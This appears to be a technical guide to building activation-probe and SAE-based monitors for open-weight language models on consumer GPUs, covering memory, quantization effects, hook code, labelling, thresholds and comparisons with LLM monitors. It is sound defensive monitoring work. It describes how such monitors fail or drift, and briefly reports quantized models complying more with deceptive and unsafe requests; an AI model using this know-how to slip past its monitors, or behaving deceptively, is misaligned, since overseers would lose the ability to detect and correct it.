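SAE size = (2dm + d + m) × bytes per number

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) uses a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with a width of 2,304. The SAE has 16,384 features and therefore about 75.5 million parameters, which take 151 MB at 16 bits. An SAE for Llama-3.1-8B with 131,072 features would have 1.07 billion parameters and take 2.1 GB. One such SAE for every layer would take 69 GB, over four times as much memory as the model.

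A monitor that only reads an SAE's features doesn't need the decoder, which is half of the SAE. If the monitor uses only a few features, it needs only their rows of the encoder, unless the SAE has to compare all its features to keep the most active ones. NeuroFilter combined an SAE's features into a single direction, weighting each by how much more it fired on privacy attacks than on harmless requests. The result was as small as a linear probe but slightly less accurate, and training it took about four million times as much computation.

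### What current cards hold

The table lists the largest models that fit on cards of each memory size with roughly 2 GB left over, unless noted otherwise. 8-bit formats count as 8.5 bits per weight and 4-bit formats as 4.5, because both also store scaling factors. Prices are US medians for August 2026 from Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026).

| Memory | Cards and prices | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
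|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | RTX 5050 ($315), RTX 5060 ($470) | Models up to about 3B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| 12 GB | RTX 5070 ($900) | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
| 16 GB | RTX 5060 Ti ($805), RTX 5080 ($1,500) | Llama-3.1-8B, short texts only | Models up to about 13B | GPT-OSS 20B; Gemma 4 26B |
| 24 GB | RTX 3090 and 4090 (older generations) | Llama-3.1-8B, longer texts | Models up to about 20B | Qwen 3.8 27B; Muse Glimmer 30B |
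| 32 GB | RTX 5090 ($4,700) | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer 30B, longer texts |

GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 26B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. This makes them faster but doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different weights.

At the August prices, the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti costs about $50 per gigabyte and the RTX 5090 about $147. For someone starting out, the cheaper card is better value because it can run an 8B model at 8 bits with several gigabytes to spare.

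Prices have risen quickly since then. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found in November that cards cost 35% more than three months earlier. The cheapest RTX 5050 in the US had risen from $310 to $420 in one month. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* attributes the high prices to AI data centres taking the supply of memory chips.

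The RTX 5090's price has risen the most. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 32 GB of memory for the card, which launched at $1,999. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* (2026) found none at the retailer Newegg for less than $6,549. When new stock arrived there, the cheapest air-cooled cards still cost at least three times the launch price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. In Germany, the cheapest card cost €7,176 on 30 November. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reports that the same model had cost as much as €8,899 in the previous two weeks, so prices may be falling.

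AMD cards offer more memory for the money than Nvidia cards. *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) listed the 16 GB Radeon RX 9060 XT at $449 earlier in the year, though TechSpot reports that Radeon prices are now rising faster than Nvidia's. Much of the software for quantization and activation work appears first for Nvidia cards, so the tools a buyer plans to use may not yet support AMD.

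### Why a 70B model is too large

Llama 3.3 70B has about 70.6 billion parameters, which take 141 billion bytes at 16 bits per parameter and 75 billion at 8.5 bits. At exactly 4 bits they would take 35.3 billion bytes, more than the 34.4 billion that a 32 GB card holds. At a more realistic 4.5 bits they take 39.7 billion bytes, not counting the memory needed to process text.

Leaving 2 GB free on that card would require about 3.7 bits per weight. Formats that small exist but damage the model more. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), which tests how quantization affects a preference a model learned in training, found that 3 bits made the base model's answers worse and 2 bits broke the model. The alternatives are to load only part of the model, keep some of it in system memory, or split it across several GPUs, which a later section covers.

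### How quantization works

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the software divides the largest absolute value in a group of weights by 7 to get a scale. It then divides each weight by the scale and rounds to a whole number. Suppose the group is 0.21, −0.07, 0.02 and −0.14. The scale is 0.03 and the stored numbers are 7, −2, 1 and −5, so the model computes with 0.21, −0.06, 0.03 and −0.15.

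One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. Smaller groups confine this effect to fewer weights but need more scales. The Q4_0 format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on PCs, stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, which adds half a bit to each 4-bit weight. *QUASAR* (2026), a paper on training models to tolerate quantization, lists Q4_0 at 4.50 bits.

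NF4, another common 4-bit format, spaces its 16 levels unevenly to suit the usual distribution of weights. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) lists Llama-3.1-8B in NF4 at about 5.5 GB, although 8 billion weights at 4 bits would take only 4 GB. Most of the difference comes from the embedding and unembedding tables, which the usual NF4 software leaves at 16 bits.

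These formats shrink only the model's weights. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits as it computes, so the KV cache and saved activations stay the same size. A hook therefore still receives 16-bit vectors.

### Whether a probe still works on a quantized model

Rounding the weights slightly changes every activation, so a probe trained on activations from the 16-bit model may misclassify some from the quantized model.

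Milder changes in precision have little effect on probes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews. Khatri then tested them on activations computed with other batch sizes and number formats, switching between 32-bit numbers, float16 and bfloat16 without quantizing the weights. When the probes read the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points and 0.08% of classifications changed.

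Probes that read generated text were less stable, with 2.8% of verdicts changing by the twentieth token. Most of these verdicts changed because rounding had led the model to write different text. Where the text differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where it matched. Most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure because they went in both directions, so a comparison of two versions of a model should also count the individual verdicts that change.

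Gemma-3-4B failed completely in float16 because some of its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can represent. The middle and later layers returned no valid numbers. Bfloat16 covers a much larger range and didn't have this problem.

Duan's experiment comes closest to testing a 16-bit monitor on a quantized model. Duan ran SAEs trained on the original models, without changing them, on activations from quantized versions given the same text. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. The last column gives the change in Gemma's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

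| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Perplexity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 98.3% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 62.4% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 38.0% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 14.5% | +46.1% |

When quantized to 6 bits, Gemma predicted text almost as well as before, but nearly half its features no longer matched those of the original model. Ordinary quality tests are therefore poor evidence that a monitor still works after quantization.

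The 4-bit result probably exaggerates the damage from common formats. Duan used a single scale for each output channel, which can cover thousands of weights, whereas Q4_0 uses one for every 32 weights. The 46% rise in perplexity also suggests that the model itself was badly damaged. At 6 bits, 92% of the strongest quarter of Gemma features, ranked by peak activation, survived, but only 5% of the weakest quarter did. A linear probe for a prominent concept might therefore keep working when a monitor that depends on a weak feature fails, though Duan didn't test probes.

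Other studies found smaller effects. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how far apart harmful and harmless content lie in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The separation fell from 5.67 standard deviations at 16 bits to 5.42 at 4 bits, a drop of 4.4%. In *Silent Alarm* (2026), 8-bit weights changed the AUROC of a measure of danger recognition by less than 0.011 in every model. At 4 bits, Gemma-9B changed very little, but a 4B Qwen model shifted towards complying with dangerous prompts.

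NeuroFilter tested probes on Qwen 2.5 32B with NF4, 8-bit and 16-bit weights. At all three precisions, accuracy was above 90% in all but the earliest layers and 100% in the middle ones. The paper doesn't specify whether a new probe was trained at each precision or one was reused. The task is also too easy to reveal small losses in accuracy from quantization, since the middle layers scored 100% at every precision.

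This evidence supports using a probe trained on a 16-bit model with the 8-bit version after a quick check. It is too limited to justify the same at 4 bits, because none of these studies clearly trained a linear safety probe at 16 bits and tested it unchanged on a 4-bit copy. A practitioner can run that test by passing a few hundred labelled texts through both versions and comparing AUROC, false alarms at the chosen threshold and individual classifications. If the probe ranks the texts about as well on both versions but its scores have shifted, a new threshold may be enough.

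Training the probe on the quantized model from the start is safer. Aiersilan did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in NF4, on a single 8 GB RTX 5060. Linear probes separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000, and the whole experiment took four to eight hours. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because each dataset had only 400 items, each score came from the best layer, and the random split could divide the true and false answers to the same question between the training and test sets. The experiment shows that useful probing is possible on an entry-level card, but not that a probe can catch errors in the model's own writing, since the answers came from the datasets.

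### Whether the quantized model behaves the same

A probe that works well on a 4-bit model describes that model, and the original may behave differently. But Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no substantial change at 4 or 8 bits in confidence, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) or the number of neurons that never activate.

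But *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* found that the learned preference shifted at 4 bits while the model remained fluent, and that using 8 bits changed nothing. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that a model with 4-bit weights complied with more deceptive and unsafe requests but followed ordinary instructions about as well as before.

An auditor who tests a 4-bit copy of a model can't assume that the result, whether or not it shows deception, also holds for the 16-bit version. But if a company serves the model at 4 bits, that is the version to test, ideally quantized with the same software.

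### Loading fewer layers or shorter texts

Loading only the layers up to the probe saves memory without changing the activations it uses. A probe on layer 16 needs only the embedding table and the first 16 layers, because later layers can't affect earlier ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 218 million parameters, so the 16 layers and the embedding table have about 4 billion parameters in total, which take up 8 GB at 16 bits. Without the later layers, the model can't generate text, so this method works only for replaying existing transcripts.

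The memory saved by loading only part of a model depends on which layer the probe reads. Aiersilan's best linear probes on the three natural-language datasets read layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama and 14 to 18 of 32 in Mistral. In Qwen they read layers 19 and 20 of 28, so using them means loading about 70% of the model. It makes sense to find the best layer with the complete model first, on rented hardware if necessary, and then load the model only up to that layer.

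A 24 GB card can hold half the layers of a 70B model if they are quantized. Those layers and the embedding table have 35.3 billion parameters, which take up 19.8 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter. A practitioner could generate transcripts with the complete model on a rented machine and replay them at home. The activations would then come from a quantized copy rather than from the model that wrote the transcripts, so the checks described above apply.

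Shortening the text also saves memory. Cutting a conversation with Llama-3.1-8B from 8,192 to 2,048 tokens frees 0.8 GB of KV cache and 0.5 GB of working memory. But the removed part may contain the evidence the monitor needs, and if it includes the system prompt, the activations for all the remaining text change. When only the working memory is too large, keeping the whole text and running prefill in chunks is better. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the 8,192-token conversation needs an eighth of the working memory it would need in a single pass.

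### Keeping the weights in system memory

Offloading keeps the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and copies each layer to the card when that layer has to run. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B takes 1.7 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on even a small card. Offloading is slow, though, because every pass copies all 141 GB. That takes 5.6 seconds at 25 GB/s, a realistic speed for many desktop graphics slots.

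This is impractical for generation, which needs one pass per token. A 500-token reply would take 47 minutes. A 4-bit copy is faster because most of it can stay on the card. If an RTX 5090 holds 30 of the copy's 39.7 GB, only about 10 GB has to be transferred to the card for each token, which takes 0.4 seconds.

Replay is much more efficient because one pass can process many complete transcripts. A batch of 32 transcripts with 1,000 tokens each needs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, since a model needs about two operations per parameter per token. A card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would take 45 seconds to run the batch, while copying the weights still takes 5.6 seconds. Most of the copying adds no time if the software copies the next layer while the current one is running. Processing 3,000 transcripts would take 94 batches and a little over an hour. Each batch needs about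 5.5 GB of working memory, so a 16 GB card is enough.

The computer also needs enough system RAM to hold the weights, and Tom's Hardware reports that RAM prices rose by 500% in 12 months. A fast solid-state drive can replace some of this RAM. At 7 GB/s, reading the weights from the drive takes 20 seconds per pass, which is less than the 45 seconds of computation.

Machines with unified memory avoid the copying because the CPU and GPU share one pool. Apple's M-series Macs and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB, both work this way. A 4-bit 70B model fits on the Spark with plenty of room for long texts, but the 16-bit version, at 141 GB, is too large. The Spark's memory delivers only about 273 GB/s, compared with roughly 1,800 GB/s on an RTX 5090. Since generating each token means reading all 39.7 GB of the 4-bit model's weights, the Spark can produce at most about seven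 tokens per second.

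## Attaching hooks and training a probe on an open-weight model

Training a linear probe takes about forty lines of Python. Most of the work is labelling texts and making sure that the saved vectors come from the intended tokens, because mistakes in either step rarely cause an error message.

### Choosing a model

Someone who wants to monitor a particular open-weight model should train the probe on that model, since probes don't generally carry over to others. A small model is enough for practice. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), Oldfield, Torr and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the activations of several Llama models. The best F1 score was 84.3 out of 100 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 85.8 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

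The practitioner should also read the model's licence. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open-weight models, restricts some downloads to users who have accepted the developer's terms and have an access token. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying models' internals, lists Llama, Mistral and Gemma among these gated models. Licences differ on commercial use and on whether a model's outputs may be used to train other models. A restriction on outputs can also affect a probe if a model wrote the probe's training texts.

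### Building labelled transcripts

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) give a good example of building a dataset in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, the texts relied too heavily on particular words, so they had it invent situations first, then write queries for each one in different tones, lengths and languages.

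GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each text and its own confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped texts with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. Words such as "minor" and "trivial" could still reveal which texts were low-stakes, so the researchers used a classifier based only on word counts to find and remove texts dominated by such words.

Dropping ambiguous texts makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier. McKenzie and colleagues filtered their evaluation data in the same way, but a deployed monitor also receives the ambiguous conversations that GPT-4o would have rated 5.

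Another defence against telltale words is to write pairs of texts that differ only in the property the probe should detect, but this is hard to do. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* uses 16 pairs per concept, including a question about building an explosive device at home and the same question about a birdhouse. The sentence structure matches, but the noun alone distinguishes the two questions, so a probe trained on such pairs may only detect dangerous nouns. The dataset should also contain harmless questions with alarming words, such as how bomb disposal works, and harmful requests in bland language.

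Labels can also leak through the prompt. If every lie in the dataset follows an instruction to lie, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction, which may have happened in the lie-detection study described earlier. If all the positive examples come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another, the probe may be able to tell them apart by formatting alone, so each source should contribute both positive and negative examples.

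If the probe is meant to detect a property of the model's behaviour, the monitored model has to write the replies itself, and each label must record what the model did, regardless of what the prompt asked for. Each record should include the text's source and situation, so that all versions of one situation can go into the same set when the data is split into training and test sets.

### Applying the chat template

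A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with special markers where turns begin and end. A chat template inserts these markers, and each model family has its own template. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, the function `apply_chat_template` applies the template that comes with the model. Without a template, the model still produces activations, but they may differ from those in real conversations, so a probe trained on them may fail in use.

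Templates can also cause less obvious errors. If the programmer converts the conversation to text before tokenizing it, the software may add the start-of-text marker twice. Some templates insert the current date, so a replay next month would differ from one today. Others delete a reasoning model's earlier reasoning once the conversation continues. Saving the token IDs when the model generates the text, and feeding those same IDs back, avoids all of these problems. For older transcripts, printing and reading the tokens of a few examples helps catch these errors.

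The template also determines the last token. With `add_generation_prompt` on, the sequence ends with the marker that opens the model's reply, so the last activation comes from just before the model starts writing. With it off, a finished transcript usually ends with an end-of-turn marker. The probe should receive the same ending in training and in use.

### Choosing a layer

The middle of the model is a sensible place to start. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Oldfield and colleagues compared several layers of Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives the average F1 scores of their linear probes.

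| Layer | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation F1 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Test F1 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 |

The choice of layer changed the test score by only about two points, but the test scores were more than ten points below the validation scores. The validation texts were a random fifth of the training data, while the test texts were a separate set. For this task, a practitioner would learn more from a better test set than from a finer search over layers.

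A reasonable procedure is to try every fourth layer, choose the one that performs best on the validation data and leave the test data unused until the end.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A transcript of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 activations at the chosen layer, but the monitor must produce one result for the whole transcript. The probe computes a score s = w·h + b for each token, and a rule combines these scores before the sigmoid. The table applies six rules to a text whose five tokens score −2, −1, 4, 1 and −2.

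| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all scores | 0 | Evidence throughout the text, or few training examples |
| Maximum | Highest score | 4 | One word or phrase can settle the matter |
| Last token | Score of the final token | −2 | Every text has the same ending, and the point of interest is just before the reply |
| Rolling mean | Average of each run of T neighbouring tokens, then the highest average | 2.5 (T = 2) | A short passage matters in a long text |
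| Softmax | Average weighted by e^(s/φ) | 1.18 (φ = 5) | High-scoring tokens should count more without deciding everything |
| Attention | Average weighted by a second learned vector | 0.8 | Several hundred examples or more, with relevant tokens in varying places |

In the softmax rule, φ is a number called the temperature. As φ approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum, and as φ grows it approaches the mean. The attention rule learns one vector q to weight the tokens and another vector v to score them:

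weight of token t = e^(q·h_t) / Σ e^(q·h_u)

score = Σ weight of token t × (v·h_t)

where each sum runs over all the tokens. The example assumes weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the fourth token counts most even though the third scores higher.

McKenzie and colleagues trained all six kinds of probe on their synthetic texts and tested them on data from other sources. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences between them, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. The maximum and rolling-mean probes came close to the best only on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words were enough to classify those dialogues. The attention and softmax probes needed about 100 training examples to outperform the mean probe.

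The best rule for combining token scores can depend on text length. Suppose 40 tokens of a 4,000-token transcript score 4 and the rest score −1. The mean is −0.95, barely above the −1 it would be without the suspicious passage, while the maximum is 4. But a harmless transcript of that length has 4,000 chances to produce one high score, so the threshold for the maximum should be set using texts about as long as those the monitor will receive.

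A linear probe only multiplies and adds, so averaging the activations and scoring the result gives exactly the same answer as averaging the scores. This doesn't hold if the scores are averaged after the sigmoid, or for the other rules that use several tokens. lmprobe, a Python library for training probes, can average before or after scoring. It can also train a probe on last tokens and then score every token, which is convenient for live monitoring. But most of those activations would be of a kind the probe wasn't trained on, so the token scores need a separate test.

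### Attaching the hook

The following code copies the residual stream after the sixteenth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The variable `conversation` holds one transcript as a list of turns.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
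    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="cuda").eval()

saved = {}

def copy_output(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["h"] = h.detach()

handle = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(copy_output)
try:
    batch = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
        conversation, return_tensors="pt", return_dict=True).to("cuda")
    with torch.no_grad():
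        model.model(**batch, use_cache=False)
finally:
    handle.remove()

h = saved["h"][0]               # one row of 4,096 numbers per token
mean = h.float().mean(dim=0)    # one vector for the transcript
```

Python counts from zero, so `layers[15]` is the sixteenth layer. PyTorch runs `copy_output` each time that layer finishes. The code runs `model.model`, which is the stack of layers without the unembedding, so the card doesn't have to hold any logits. An 8-bit version of the model works with the same hook on a 16 GB card.

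The `finally` block removes the hook even if the run fails. The Kempner Institute warns that a hook left on the model after an error stays active in every later run. The code also calls the module as a function, because calling its `forward` method directly would skip any hook attached to that module.

To check that the hook is in the right place, the programmer can compare its vectors with the residual stream, which Transformers returns at every layer if `output_hidden_states=True` is set. Entry 0 of this output is the embedding, so entry 16 should match the vectors from `layers[15]`. The last entry does not match the last layer's vectors, because in Llama models Transformers applies the final normalisation to it first.

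### Choosing a tool

The hook above is enough for a probe on one layer. Other tools save time when studying attention heads, comparing several model families, or changing activations as well as reading them.

| Tool | What it exposes | Models | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers' hidden-state output | Residual stream after the embedding and every layer | Most language models in Transformers | Returns all layers at once and can't change them |
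| PyTorch hooks | Inputs and outputs of any module, which a hook can also change | Any PyTorch model | Module names differ between families |
| TransformerLens 3 | Residual stream, attention patterns and MLP activations under uniform names | 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release | Multi-GPU and quantized loading still unsettled at release |
| NNsight | Values inside the model, which the user's code can read or change during a run | PyTorch models, locally or on a remote service | Has its own programming style to learn |
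| nnterp | The same values as NNsight, under common names | Transformer families that it has mapped | Covers fewer models than NNsight |

The hidden-state output is the easiest to use but wastes memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, it keeps 33 sets of vectors, and the probe uses only one.

Earlier versions of TransformerLens rebuilt each supported model inside the library, which delayed support for new models and risked small differences from the originals. The April 2026 version keeps the Transformers model and attaches uniform hook points to it, as Larson explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026). Larson, the library's main maintainer, plans to remove the old loader in the next major version.

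The old loader rewrote some weights by default, for example by centring those that write to the residual stream, while the new one leaves the weights as they are. A probe trained on activations from the old loader may therefore give wrong scores on activations from the unprocessed weights. Training and monitoring should use the same setting, and TransformerLens' migration guide describes a compatibility mode that restores the old processing.

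### Saving the activations

Saving every activation takes a surprising amount of space. For 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, one layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs

10,000 × 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 82 GB

Saving only the average activations of each transcript takes 82 MB for one layer and 2.6 GB for all 32 layers. Saving the activations of every token at every layer would take 2.6 TB.

Running the transcripts twice therefore makes sense. The first run saves the mean activation and the last token's activation at every layer. These take about 5.2 GB and are enough to compare layers. If the mean is too crude, a second run saves every token's activation at the best layer. Training an attention probe usually requires this second run, because the mean doesn't show what each token contributed. Someone who only wants to train a per-token classifier can instead save the activations of 50 random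 tokens from each transcript, which take 4.1 GB.

NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, has no bfloat16 format, so the Kempner Institute advises converting bfloat16 activations to 32 bits before saving them as NumPy files, or saving them in PyTorch's own format. Converting them to float16 instead saves space but can turn very large activations into infinities, as happened with Gemma in Khatri's experiment. The Kempner Institute also estimates that copying activations to system memory makes a run take about 1.5 times as long.

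### Training the probe

The usual method is logistic regression, which chooses the weights w and the bias b that minimise

L = −Σ [y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, p is the probe's score after the sigmoid, and the sum runs over the training examples. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, even with random labels, so its accuracy on the training data doesn't show how well it will classify new examples.

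```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(),
                      LogisticRegression(C=0.01, max_iter=500))
probe.fit(X_train, y_train)
scores = probe.decision_function(X_val)
threshold = np.quantile(scores[y_val == 0], 0.99)
```

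`X_train` and `X_val` contain one averaged activation per row. The scaler gives every entry the same spread, so a few large entries don't dominate. The setting `C` is 1/λ. Oldfield and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100 and kept the one that did best on validation data.

With very few examples, it is simpler to set w to the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. This leaves only the threshold to choose.

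The probe's score means little without baselines. lmprobe includes classifiers that use only word counts or text length, as well as probes on the embeddings and on a random direction. If word counts do nearly as well as the probe, the labels are probably leaking through the vocabulary. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still scores well on validation data, there is a mistake in the split or the evaluation.

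Labelled examples from the setting where the monitor will run are especially valuable. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes on real examples from the evaluation sources, and just 32 examples improved performance. With more, the probes outperformed Llama-70B prompted as a classifier. The synthetic texts remained useful even with 256 real examples.

### Setting the threshold

It is usually better to derive the threshold from an acceptable false-positive rate than to use 0.5, which is arbitrary. The last line of the code above does this for a rate of 1% by finding the score that 99% of negative validation examples stay below.

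This requires many negative examples. With 1,000, only ten lie above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. A target of 0.1% needs about 10,000 negatives for the same precision. Negatives are usually easy to collect because most ordinary conversations are harmless, but someone has to check that the highest-scoring ones really are negative.

The share of positive cases in real use, called the base rate, determines how many alarms are correct. If π is the base rate, R the share of positive cases that the monitor catches and F the false-positive rate, then

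share of alarms that are correct = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows what these rates would mean for 100,000 conversations.

| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21,500 | 500 | 98% |
| 7% | 3,010 | 930 | 76% |
| 1% | 430 | 990 | 30% |
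| 0.1% | 43 | 999 | 4% |

The test sets in that study had equal numbers of high- and low-stakes conversations, as in the first row. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, someone using the same probe would have to check about 24 alarms to find each real case, and would still miss 57 of every 100 high-stakes conversations. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the conversation to a more careful check, but not if it blocks the user.

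### Testing on a held-out source

The final test should use texts from a source not used in training. Before running it, the practitioner fixes the layer, the rule for combining scores, the weights and the threshold. The test then measures the detection rate and the actual false-positive rate on the new source at that threshold.

A probe's false-alarm rate on new data often differs from the target. Oldfield and colleagues trained a linear probe on WildGuardMix with activations from Gemma-3-27B, then applied it to other datasets with the same threshold of 0.5. In ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, it caught 79% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. In an OpenAI moderation dataset, it caught 85% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 32.6% of the harmless ones. It caught 99% of the prompts in HarmBench, but all of those are harmful, so false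 alarms were impossible.

About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, and this low base rate helps explain why only 33% of the probe's alarms were correct.

Some of these errors come from different definitions of harm. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but the nonlinear probes in the same paper flagged it. A probe learns the labelling policy of its training data along with the concept, and moving the threshold can't correct a difference in policy. Reading a sample of the false alarms first helps the practitioner decide whether to move the threshold or relabel the data and retrain.

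Researchers normally calculate the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate from the test scores, which amounts to choosing the threshold after seeing the test labels. But a deployed monitor has to use a threshold chosen from earlier data. Reporting the detection rate with both thresholds shows how much of a poor result comes from the threshold and how much from the probe's ranking of the texts.

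### Failures and their signs

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The hook saves nothing | The layer didn't run, or the module returned an unusual object | Check for a tensor of the expected shape after the first run |
| The shape is right but the values differ from the hidden-state output | Wrong layer, or a tuple whose first part isn't the full residual stream | Inspect everything the module returns |
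| Every text gives nearly the same last vector | The code reads padding or the wrong marker | Print the token at the chosen position |
| A text's score changes a lot with the batch | The average includes padding | Use the attention mask |
| A new hook has no effect | The software compiled the model before the programmer added the hook | Attach the hook first, or switch compilation off |
| Attention scores are missing | Fused attention never stores them | Switch to eager attention |
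| Word counts predict the label almost perfectly | The labels leak through the text | Rebuild the dataset |

Padding is the easiest of these to overlook. To process texts of different lengths together, the software fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. If a 300-token text shares a batch with a 1,000-token one, a plain average over its positions mixes 300 real vectors with 700 padding vectors. If the padding comes at the end, position −1 holds a padding token instead of the text's last token. The attention mask marks the real tokens, and the code should use it to choose which vectors to average or read. One can test this by running the same text alone and in a batch with longer texts. The results should match apart from small rounding differences.

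Some modules return several objects in a tuple. The Kempner Institute's software saves the first one, but if a module returns a more complicated structure, it saves nothing, without warning. The first object can also be incomplete. In some models run by vLLM, a program for serving models quickly, each layer returns two tensors, the latest update and the rest of the residual stream, which must be added together to get the full vector.

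Constable (2023) writes in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* that hooks should work with `torch.compile`, which turns a model's Python code into faster code, if the programmer attaches them before compiling and doesn't change them afterwards. The Kempner Institute's guide states that hooks still work after compilation, but this is true only under that condition. By default, PyTorch doesn't check for later changes, so it may ignore a hook added after compilation. vLLM has a similar problem with CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded series of GPU operations without running the Python code. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* therefore sets `enforce_eager=True` when it attaches hooks in vLLM.

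Fused attention computes its output without storing the full table of attention scores, so a hook can't copy the scores. Eager attention is slower but stores the table. For an 8,192-token text, the scores of one layer's 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take up 4.3 GB at 16 bits. A probe on the residual stream doesn't need the scores, so it works with fused attention.

### How small probes compare with language-model monitors

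A linear probe can match much larger monitors on data similar to its training data. Oldfield and colleagues compared a probe at layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B with language models on the WildGuardMix test set.

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| Polynomial probe, 1.38 million parameters | 88.5 |
| Linear probe, 5,377 parameters | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.2 |
| o3-mini | 82.0 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 76.9 |
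| ShieldGemma-2B | 69.9 |

The comparison favours the probes because they had trained on tens of thousands of WildGuardMix prompts, while the language models were not fine-tuned on this data or given optimised instructions. The language models are also older, and newer ones may do better. The probes' small parameter counts exclude Gemma itself, but if Gemma is already answering the user, getting its activations takes almost no extra compute.

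The polynomial probe adds terms to the linear one so that it can use combinations of entries. For an activation z, its score is

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The vectors u and the numbers λ are learned. The researchers trained the terms one degree at a time and kept the earlier ones fixed, so a user who stops after w·z has exactly the linear probe. The extra terms can therefore run only when the linear score is uncertain. On WildGuardMix the full version gained just 1.6 points, but on ToxicChat it reduced false alarms from 12.5% to 8.0% and raised detection from 79% to 82%. The authors did not test it with small datasets, where its 1.38 million parameters could easily overfit.

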